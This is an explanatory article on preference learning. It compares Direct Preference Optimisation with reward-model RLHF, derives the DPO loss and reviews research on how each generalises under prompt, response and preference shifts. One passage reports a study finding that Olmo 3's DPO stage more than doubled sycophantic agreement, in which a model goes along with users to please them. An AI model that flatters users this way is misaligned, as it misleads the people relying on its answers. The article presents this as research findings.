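# Direct preference optimisation and reward-model training under changing and unfamiliar preferences

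## How a model learns from preferences, with and without a reward model

Pre-training on a large collection of documents teaches a large language model to continue a passage plausibly, but this does not ensure that it answers questions well. Developers therefore train it further, in a phase called post-training. Much of the data they use in this phase comes from people, or other models in their place, who read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one.

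Two families of methods use such judgements to train a language model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback with a reward model (reward-model RLHF) first trains a scorer on the judgements, then trains the language model to write answers that score well. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the judgements without a separate scorer or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it as a simpler alternative in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Both methods start from the same data and arrive at the same model under ideal conditions, but real training falls short of those conditions. Rafailov and colleagues reported early signs that DPO generalises about as well as reward-model RLHF, but they listed its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs among the questions that needed fuller study.

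### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled as preferred (the chosen answer) and the other as not preferred (the rejected answer). In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a user asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen answer is a draft of a polite apology with a new deadline, and the rejected one is advice to claim to be busy and let the professor deal with it.

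A pair records which answer won and not by how much. To get from wins to amounts, both methods usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

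The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Zeng and colleagues set out one derivation of the formula, in which a reader adds random noise of a particular shape to each answer's reward and picks the answer with the larger total. This treats disagreement between labels as chance variation around one shared reward, which is a strong assumption. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, concede that it is not reasonable for labels pooled across many raters, but they adopt it for most of their analysis, as does most of the field.

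The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a given prompt does not change any of the predicted preferences. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

### The route through a reward model

Reward-model RLHF has three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference model in later training.

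Next they fit the reward. In the standard procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the fine-tuned model produces two answers to each prompt and people mark the better. An explicit reward model then learns to reproduce the marks. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned model with an added output layer that gives each answer a single score. Its training minimises

−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ),

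averaged over the pairs. This is ordinary two-way classification: the loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one.

In the last step the language model, now called the policy because reinforcement learning treats it as a probability distribution over answers, writes fresh answers to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and training shifts probability towards the answers with higher scores. The quantity to maximise is

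average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another; here it is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). The coefficient β (beta) sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging it. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy could collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The prompts in this step need no human labels, so the policy can practise on many more prompts than the preference data contain.

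Developers cannot differentiate the objective directly because a model produces text in discrete tokens, so they use reinforcement learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much each update can change a token's probability, and it uses an additional network, the critic, to estimate how well an unfinished answer is likely to score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the critic by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing each one's reward with the group's average.

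### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective and solves it analytically. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the full derivation, which has four main steps.

**The best policy for a given reward.** Dividing the objective by β and flipping its sign turns the task into minimising the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β. Now define a new distribution:

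π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise equals KL( π ‖ π_opt ) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π_opt. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by an amount that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled.

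This result alone does not give a training method. Z(x) runs over every possible text, and nobody can compute it.

**The reward in terms of the policy.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

**The cancelling constant.** The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so they share the term β log Z(x), and subtraction removes it:

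P(chosen preferred) = σ( β log( π_opt(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) ) − β log( π_opt(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) ) ).

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can report for a given text.

**The loss.** The optimal policy is still unknown, so DPO puts the model in training, π, in its place and adjusts it until the formula fits the recorded preferences:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log( π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) ) − β log( π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) ) ), averaged over the pairs.

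The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). This expression is the implicit reward, the score that a DPO-trained model assigns to an answer through its own probabilities. DPO therefore still fits a reward, but without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function matches one of this form up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Such shifts affect neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so the substitution loses no generality in principle.

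For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 relative to the reference model, while lowering that of the rejected answer by 5. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, so the margin between them is 0.7. Since σ(0.7) is about 0.67, the model now represents a 67% chance that a person would prefer the chosen answer, up from 50% before training, when the margin was zero. The loss on this pair has dropped from 0.69 to 0.40.

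That modest change reflects large shifts in probability. The chosen answer has become about 7 times as probable as before, and the rejected one about 150 times less probable. A modelled preference of 90% would require a margin of 2.2, which at this β means a gap of 22 in log-probability. Each training step follows the gradient of the loss, which pushes the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. Both pushes carry the same weight, which shrinks as the implicit reward comes to rank the pair correctly. In the example, the weight has fallen from 0.50 to 0.33. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

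Training need not raise the chosen answer's probability, because the loss depends only on the margin. If the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected answer's by 8, the margin would still be 0.7 and the loss would be the same. Lambert describes a known weakness of DPO, which is that training often lowers the probability of both answers, the rejected one by more. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which may not appear in the data at all.

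In exchange, DPO takes much less computation than PPO. It needs only the policy and the reference model, and developers can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, in advance. PPO also needs a reward model and a critic, and it has to generate text throughout training. DPO also did better on quality in the first comparison, by Rafailov and colleagues. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. However, their models had at most 6 billion parameters, and Lambert notes that reinforcement learning did slightly better in several later studies.

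### When the two routes reach the same policy

The derivation shows that reward-model RLHF and DPO share an objective, but whether they reach the same result depends on further conditions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that both methods attain the value of the optimal policy if the reward model can represent the true reward, the policy model can represent the optimal policy for that reward, preference data is unlimited, and each method fully optimises its own objective.

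Swamy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion under a different assumption. They suppose that the reward model can express exactly the same functions as a policy's log-probabilities. Fitting a reward and then optimising against it then gives the same result as fitting the policy directly. When a reference model is included, their theorem also requires that the network can represent the best policies. The result holds for any amount of data, because both procedures fit the same pairs with the same functions. Shi and colleagues need unlimited data because they allow the reward learner to exploit structure in the reward, which can give it a better estimate than DPO when there are few pairs.

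None of the conditions holds in practice. Reward models often differ in size from the policies they train. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 case in which a reward model with 6 billion parameters guided a policy with 175 billion. When one of the two networks cannot represent what it needs to learn, either method can perform better. Preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so many different policies fit them equally well, and the two methods may arrive at different ones. Developers also stop both kinds of training early. Any difference between the methods on unfamiliar prompts or under changed preferences must come from one of these failed conditions.

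In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for one more condition: the reference model must not give the rejected answers too much more probability than the chosen ones. The hazard they identify is real. If the reference model in the worked example had given the rejected answer a log-probability 10 higher than the chosen one, training would have narrowed that gap by 7, to 3. The implicit reward would rank the pair correctly and the loss would have fallen, but the model would still be about 20 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one.

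It is less clear that this result separates DPO from reward-model RLHF. The KL penalty ties both methods to the same reference model, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal RLHF policy can also give the rejected answer the higher probability. The substitution that produces DPO uses only the change from the reference model, so it stays valid whichever answer is more probable under the optimal policy. The two optima can differ only if some other assumption fails. One such assumption is that labels for the same pair sometimes disagree, as the Bradley–Terry model implies. If every pair has a single fixed label, DPO can keep lowering its loss indefinitely by widening the margin, but an explicit reward model fitted to the same labels would also spread its scores without limit. The result is best read as a warning about poor starting points, which applies to both methods, and it does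 not change the conditions of Shi and colleagues.

### Where the answers come from

The two routes also differ in whose answers the model learns from. On-policy data are answers the current model has just produced. Off-policy data come from anywhere else, such as human writers, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, separate this from the distinction between offline and online training, which concerns whether the dataset stays fixed or new data keep arriving. In their account, off-policy data can show a model behaviour it would rarely produce unaided, while on-policy data correct it in the situations it actually gets into.

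Reward-model RLHF learns from a fixed collection of preference pairs and, in the reinforcement learning step, from fresh answers that the policy generates. DPO in its original form learns only from the fixed pairs. Even if the model itself wrote the answers in those pairs, they become off-policy as soon as training changes the model. If another model wrote them, they are off-policy from the start, and Rafailov and colleagues recommend reducing this mismatch by first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers.

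Developers can also keep the DPO loss and refresh the data. In iterative DPO, they repeatedly sample answers from the current model, have a judge label them, and train on the new pairs. Online DPO does the same continuously. *Ministral 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, describes an example. For each prompt, the current model writes two answers, and a pairwise reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one. The loss weights the two answers by those probabilities, whereas ordinary DPO treats one as the winner. Any answer that gets stuck in an endless loop is automatically treated as the worse one. Mistral's developers found that this method aligned the models with human preferences significantly better than DPO on fixed data.

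Online DPO of this kind brings back a learned judge, whose errors pass into the labels, but it still avoids the reinforcement learning algorithm. Shi and colleagues narrow the gap between the two families further in theory. They show that the online DPO loss approximates the RLHF objective when the pairs are sampled in a suitable way and the implicit reward is already close to the true one.

### How current recipes combine the methods

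Most research comparisons are between DPO and PPO with a scalar reward model. Developers' published recipes from late 2025 and 2026 rarely present that choice. They add rewards that don't depend on preferences, from programs that check whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. Reinforcement learning on these verifiable rewards now makes up much of post-training, and the recipes differ in how much they also train on preferences.

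Some training pipelines have no preference-tuning stage. Mellum 2, a model from the software company JetBrains, goes from supervised fine-tuning straight to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every training prompt had a programmatic test, so the developers didn't need a reward model, whose noise could obscure the training signal. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning.

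Other developers keep preferences within reinforcement learning but replace the scalar scorer with a generative reward model, a language model that writes out an assessment. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning across 21 environments with verifiable rewards, a separate stage for software engineering, and a final stage of RLHF. That final stage uses a generative reward model trained on human preference data. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialist models trained by fine-tuning and GRPO, with rule-based checks where a task allows them. For other tasks, the policy itself acts as the generative reward model and assesses answers against written criteria. DeepSeek then combines more than ten of these specialists by training a single model, on answers it generates itself, to match their output probabilities.

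DPO is still used, mainly as one of several training stages. *Limite 1B* (2026) trains a small model with a long stage of imitating a stronger model, then a short DPO run, then alternating rounds of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Mistral uses online DPO last, after GRPO, in training its reasoning models. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, puts DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

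*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines that middle stage. In 125,000 of the Olmo 3 pairs, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer. Nobody judged these answers individually, on the assumption that the larger model's text is generally better. The pairs are therefore off-policy, and the preference they encode is a difference between two models. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with what a user says to please them, more than doubled after the DPO stage. Later reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards did not remove it.

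## What can change between training and use

A trained model's users may ask different questions from those in its preference data, read answers from a different source, or have different tastes from the people who labelled the pairs. These changes have different remedies but cannot be distinguished by several of the usual measures.

### The three parts of preference data

The probability of drawing a particular labelled pair is a product of three terms:

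p(x, y₁, y₂, s) = p(x) · p(y₁, y₂ | x) · p(s | x, y₁, y₂).

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and s records which answer the rater preferred. The first term describes how often each prompt occurs, the second which answers appear for a given prompt, and the third how people choose between them. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use this factorisation to design a version of DPO that tolerates shifts. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, start from nearly the same factorisation and point out that developers can choose the prompts and the models that write the answers, but not the preferences.

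A prompt shift changes only p(x). Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, give the example of a reward model that learns from prompts in one domain and then labels answers to prompts from another. A response shift keeps the prompts the same but changes p(y₁, y₂ | x), as when a different model writes the answers. Preference drift changes only p(s | x, y₁, y₂), so the same people, or their successors, choose differently between the same two answers to the same prompt. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, list new information, social influence and changes in who is asked among the causes of preference drift.

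The last of these causes can move the preference term even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 80% of one group of users and 30% of another prefer the shorter of two answers. If the groups are equally large, 55% of all users prefer it. If the second group grows to four fifths of users, the figure falls to 40% and the majority preference flips. Jian and Yang treat such changes in the mix of groups as a separate level of shift, but in data without group labels they look the same as a change of opinion.

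Changing the dataset usually changes more than one factor at once. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on one collection of helpfulness judgements and tests them on others. The collections can differ in their prompts, answer styles and rater instructions, so a drop in accuracy from one to another does not show which difference caused it.

### Shifts from outside and shifts from training

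New users, subjects and opinions come from outside the training process. Training also causes a shift, because it changes the answers the model writes. In reward-model RLHF, the reward model then has to score these new answers.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show which terms this change affects. They calculate how much more likely a given labelled pair is under the current policy than under the original one. The prompt term and the preference term are the same in both cases and cancel, which leaves

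weight = π_now(chosen|x) · π_now(rejected|x) / ( π_start(chosen|x) · π_start(rejected|x) ).

If training has made the chosen answer three times as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the weight is 1.5. The shift that training causes is therefore a pure response shift. Jian and Yang's method leaves this shift out by holding the answer term fixed, on the grounds that an offline dataset has fixed pairs. The pairs DPO trains on are fixed, but the trained model writes its own answers once people use it.

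Developers can collect new labels on the policy's latest answers, but the reward model then influences its own future training data, because it shapes the policy that produces those answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this "auto-induced distributional shift" and warns that the reward model's errors are hard to correct through feedback once the policy stops producing varied answers.

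### What more of the old data can repair

To see why the distinction matters, suppose someone asks "What should I wear to an interview at a software company?" in 2005 and again in 2025. Answer A recommends a suit, and answer B recommends jeans and a plain shirt.

In the first case, only the prompts change. In both years 80% of people prefer A, but the question makes up one prompt in 10,000 in 2005 and one in 100 in 2025. A dataset of 10,000 pairs from 2005 contains about one label on this question, which is too few to learn from. More data from 2005 fixes the problem, though slowly, because ten million pairs contain about a thousand such labels, and these still reflect people's preferences in 2025.

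Now suppose that the question is equally common in 2005 and 2025, but the share of people who prefer A falls from 80% to 30%. With 1,000 labels from 2005, the estimate of A's share is 80% with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. With 100,000 labels, the standard error falls to about 0.13 points but the estimate is still 80%, so the extra labels make it more precise without bringing it closer to the 2025 share. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted reward of A exceeds that of B by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, while the difference that matches opinion in 2025 is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85.

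Adding new labels helps only partly if the labels are undated. Equal numbers from each year give a share of 55%, which is wrong for both years. Son and colleagues observe that ordinary methods treat this disagreement as label noise and weight old and new labels equally. Their method uses dated labels and a Bradley–Terry model whose rewards vary with time.

Old data can correct for prompt and response shifts only if they include the relevant prompts and answers at least occasionally and the reward model is flexible enough to fit the true preferences everywhere. Ackermann and colleagues assume that it generally is not. A less flexible model is fitted mainly to the most common answers in its training data, even if it fits other answers poorly, and unlimited data from the old policy would not change this. Ackermann and colleagues therefore retrain the reward model on the old pairs with the weights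 above, so that pairs the current policy is likely to write count for more. Such reweighting cannot correct for preference drift without new information, because the weights would need the ratio of new to old preference probabilities, which developers can learn only from new labels.

### New wording and new subjects

A second distinction is how much the text differs from the training text. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines a token-level shift as one in which answers resemble the training answers in meaning but use different tokens. In a domain shift, the subject or task is different.

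Paraphrasing is the clearest example of a token-level change. Razin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword the answers in a test set and kept the original preference labels. This assumes that rewording does not change which answer is better. That is reasonable for factual content but less so for tone.

They also count a French translation of the answers as a token-level shift, since the meaning stays the same while almost every token changes. But a reward built on a model with weak French may fail because of that weakness, which is a different fault from relying on familiar words. The language of the prompt matters too, so *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) varied the language of prompts and answers separately when testing reward models.

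The same mathematics problems can count as a domain shift or a token-level shift, depending on the training data. Razin and colleagues classed the mathematics part of RewardBench, a standard test set, as a domain shift for reward models trained on general chat, but as a token-level shift for those trained on a different mathematics collection. The label is also a matter of degree, because two different equations do not have the same meaning, as two paraphrases do.

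Token-level and domain shifts are changes in the text, so neither covers a fluent answer that has gone out of favour. In the interview example, the prompt, the answers and the subject all stayed the same, but preferences changed. A model could handle both kinds of shift perfectly and still give the advice people preferred in 2005.

### What the measures can hide

Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which a reward scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%. The measure ignores the size of the margin and counts every mistake equally, although mistakes have very different effects on reinforcement learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves in a simplified setting that a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never writes has a negligible effect. Some mistakes can help, because a mediocre answer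 that the policy already writes often can gain probability and stall training for a long time. A reward that wrongly scores such an answer low can steer the policy towards better ones.

Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a comparison answer, usually excluding ties. Zhang and Ranganath argue it is the right basis for evaluation. They require a measure to rise with the probability that people prefer an answer and to weight prompts and answers by how often they occur. They prove that only win rates, or versions that rescale the preference probability, meet both conditions. Ranking accuracy fails the second condition because the model might never write either answer in a test pair.

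A win rate depends on the opponent and the judge. A model that wins 70% of comparisons against weak answers may be worse than one that wins 55% against strong answers. The judge is often another language model, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reviews evidence that such judges favour answers in a particular position and answers they wrote themselves. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found biases towards certain formatting, and a length bias that varied between model families. These errors can change conclusions. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), raw verdicts from GPT-4.1-mini ranked six models in a different order from human votes. If people's preferences have changed since the judge's training data was collected, the judge may also keep rewarding answers that people no longer want.

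The generalisation gap is the score on data like the training data minus the score on held-out data of another kind. If a model wins on 80% of prompts in its training domain and 60% in a new domain, its gap is 20 points. A second version that wins on 64% and 60% has a gap of only 4 points, but it is no better in the new domain and much worse in the old one. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports a similar result, in which one change to DPO training cut the gap from 31.8 points to 11.0 while the win rate in the new domain slipped from 58.1% to 56.8%. A gap can also reflect the difficulty of the new task, and the same study found a 29-point gap in a model before it had any preference training.

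Reporting both scores avoids the confusion. Le and colleagues also propose a net transfer score, which is the improvement over a baseline in the new domain minus any loss against that baseline in the training domain. With the first version above as the baseline, the second scores 0 − 16 = −16. In one of their experiments, a reward model gained 9.95 points of accuracy over its baseline on an unfamiliar dataset but lost 15.67 in its training domain, for a net score of −5.72.

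When a model learns several preferences in sequence, retention compares its performance on an earlier preference before and after the later training. The drop alone can mislead, because a model that learned little can lose only a little. For example, a model that falls from 90% to 72% drops further than one that falls from 60% to 58%, but it still performs better. Retention is also desirable only while people still hold the earlier preference, which they may no longer do after preference drift.

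### Ranking answers and writing them

A reward can rank answers well while the trained model writes them badly, even in DPO, where one model does both. Razin and colleagues showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one can be very hard. They used the DPO loss to train a model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of valid and invalid routes. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, but the model wrote no valid cycles.

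An implicit reward can rank answers correctly even when the trained model almost never writes a correct one, because the reward measures change from the reference model. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can place every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model wrote a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model would write one at most about once in 45 million.

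Another way to rank answers is by the model's raw probability for each. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, also use the term ranking accuracy for this measure, though it can disagree with the implicit reward. They found that Zephyr-7B-DPO, a chat model, gave the chosen answer the higher probability in only 42% of pairs from one dataset. Length explains part of this, because longer texts have lower total probability, but adjusting for length raised the figure only to 54%. They calculated that perfect training would have given about 99% without the length adjustment, at a mid-range value of β. They also found that this accuracy and win rate rise together while the model is close to its reference, but move in opposite directions once the model has moved too far from it.

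In reward-model RLHF, one network ranks answers and another writes them, and the accuracy of the ranking can be just as weakly related to the quality of the writing. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy separately against two generative reward models whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed. The reward model behind the collapse had more often picked the right answer for a wrong reason, such as its formatting. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise reports that a higher RewardBench score did not always produce a better policy, and that a reward model with 7 billion parameters encouraged longer answers while one with 72 billion kept lengths stable.

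*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) studied preferences that vary from person to person. It compared three benchmarks' rankings of a set of reward models with the performance of policies trained against those models using PPO. The rank correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Shang and colleagues predicted the trained model's performance better by weighting each ranking mistake by its likely harm to training, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

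## How well each kind of reward ranks unfamiliar answers

Ranking accuracy doesn't fully predict how a trained model will write, but it can be measured in the same way for an explicit reward model and for DPO's implicit reward. Researchers can train both from the same language model on the same preference pairs, then test them on the same unfamiliar answers. Lin and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that the two kinds of reward differ in accuracy.

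### The comparison across datasets

Lin and colleagues started with three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, whose names give their approximate size in billions of parameters. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model from each, using one of three preference datasets. Chatbot Arena contains people's votes between two chatbots' answers, HH-RLHF contains people's choices between answers from an Anthropic assistant, and UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's judgements of answers from several models.

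They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own training set and on five other datasets: the two remaining training sets, a collection of summaries, Nectar (chat answers ranked by GPT-4) and WebGPT (answers to questions from a Reddit forum). The table shows ranking accuracy in per cent, averaged over three random seeds.

| Base model | Training set | Own dataset: explicit | Own dataset: implicit | Five others: explicit | Five others: implicit |
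|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Chatbot Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Chatbot Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Chatbot Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
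| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

On familiar data, the two rewards performed about equally well. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of runs, and both kinds averaged about 77% accuracy over the nine rows. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in 95% of runs, averaging 66.3% against 63.5% for the implicit reward. Across all their tests under distribution shift, including two controlled ones, Lin and colleagues found that the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

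Outside their training set, the explicit models lost about 10 points of accuracy and the implicit rewards about 13. Both losses are much larger than the implicit rewards' 3-point shortfall, but that shortfall is still about a sixth of the explicit models' 16-point advantage over chance.

Results on individual datasets were less uniform than the averages. For Gemma-2B, the implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit model in 4 of the 15 pairings of a training set with an unfamiliar test set. After training on Chatbot Arena, it ranked 68.8% of Nectar pairs correctly, against 67.8% for the explicit model. After training on HH-RLHF, it was 5 points behind on Nectar. Lin and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena and Nectar are both chat datasets, so the shift between them is mild. However, the implicit reward trained on HH-RLHF conversations was also slightly ahead on summaries, which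 are a different task.

Results on RewardBench were also mixed for Gemma-2B. The implicit reward scored 4 points higher than the explicit one after training on Chatbot Arena, but 6 to 7 points lower after training on the other two datasets. The explicit model therefore tends to do better across datasets, with many exceptions, and Razin and colleagues later found that which one does better depends on the type of shift.

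### Changing the prompts or the answers

Because these datasets differ in several ways at once, Lin and colleagues also ran two narrower tests with Gemma-2B.

For the prompt shift, they trained both rewards on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, with both sets labelled by the same group of people. For the response shift, they trained on UltraFeedback and kept its validation prompts, but collected new answers from the standard instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and a version that had also gone through iterative DPO. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs under UltraFeedback's original protocol, which kept the standard of judgement close to that of the training data.

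The explicit reward model ranked the unfamiliar pairs better in both tests. The response-shift test isolates a single change better than the prompt-shift test, because summaries of news articles differ from summaries of Reddit posts in content as well as in prompt. Both tests used a single small base model, so they show that either shift can produce the difference but not how large it usually is.

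### The effect on further training

A less accurate reward matters most when developers use it to label new data. Lin and colleagues tested this with iterative DPO, again starting from Gemma-2B. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model on UltraFeedback, then switched to new prompts. In each of two rounds, the current model generated eight answers to every prompt, and the answers scored highest and lowest by the reward under test became a new preference pair.

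They tested the models on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions on which a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. The original model won 5.88% of comparisons, and ordinary DPO raised this to 10.09%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.86% with labels from the explicit model, but only to 11.13% with labels from the implicit reward. Most of the improvement came in the first round.

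The explicit model's labels added 3.8 points to the win rate of ordinary DPO, and the implicit reward's labels added 1.0. Better generalisation may not account for all of this difference. With Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit model was already 2.7 points more accurate on familiar data, so it might have been the better labeller even without a shift. Lin and colleagues also do not report how much the results varied between seeds. The experiment supports using a separate reward model to label new pairs, but it does not compare DPO with reinforcement learning, since both arms used the DPO loss.

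### How far the result reaches

Lin and colleagues trained the explicit reward models for one pass through the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the DPO models for two passes at 1 × 10⁻⁶, with β set to 0.03. They chose both sets of values by measuring the Gemma models' accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, then reused them for Mistral-7B and for the other training sets.

Tuning each method separately is reasonable, but the settings that work best on familiar data may not work best on unfamiliar data. For Gemma-7B, the implicit reward's accuracy on familiar pairs ranged from 78.1% to 80.5% depending on the settings. That range is nearly as wide as the average difference between the two rewards under shift. Tuning on unfamiliar pairs could have narrowed or widened that difference.

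Some of the individual differences are also within the noise. Gemma-7B's explicit model trained on Chatbot Arena was ahead by 1.0 point on the other datasets, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.1 between seeds. The stronger evidence is that the explicit model was ahead in all nine rows of the table. All the models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and the training data covered English chat, instructions and summaries. The study doesn't show whether the difference persists in much larger models or after training on code and mathematics.

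### Explicit reward models also degrade

Explicit reward models can still be unreliable, despite their advantage over implicit ones. In an early test, published in 2023 as *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues took an explicit model trained to judge English summaries and translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The model's accuracy was 72.3% on the English originals, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated summaries and 64.4% with both translated.

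They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a calibrated model gives its choices an 80% probability, it is right 80% of the time. The average mismatch rose from 14.5 percentage points in English to 20.0 with translated summaries, but fell to 10.8 when only the prompts changed.

LeVine and colleagues varied the size of the distribution shift by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random. When they altered a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. Once the text was mostly nonsense, confidence dropped too, and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank. If newer reward models behave the same way, their confidence is least reliable on answers slightly outside their training data, and a policy reaches such answers early in reinforcement learning.

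Le and colleagues used explicit reward models of 8 billion parameters to measure how much of a drop in score between datasets comes from poor transfer and how much from a harder test. A Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human helpfulness judgements, scored 79.3% on that dataset and 61.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. A model trained on the Anthropic data scored 72.6% there, so about 12 points of the 18-point drop reflect poor transfer and the rest reflects a harder test. Across all their pairs of datasets, models trained on a different dataset scored 5.2 points lower than those trained on the target data. Occasionally they scored higher. For example, a model trained on one harmlessness dataset scored 96.5% on another, while the model trained on that second dataset scored 89.3%.

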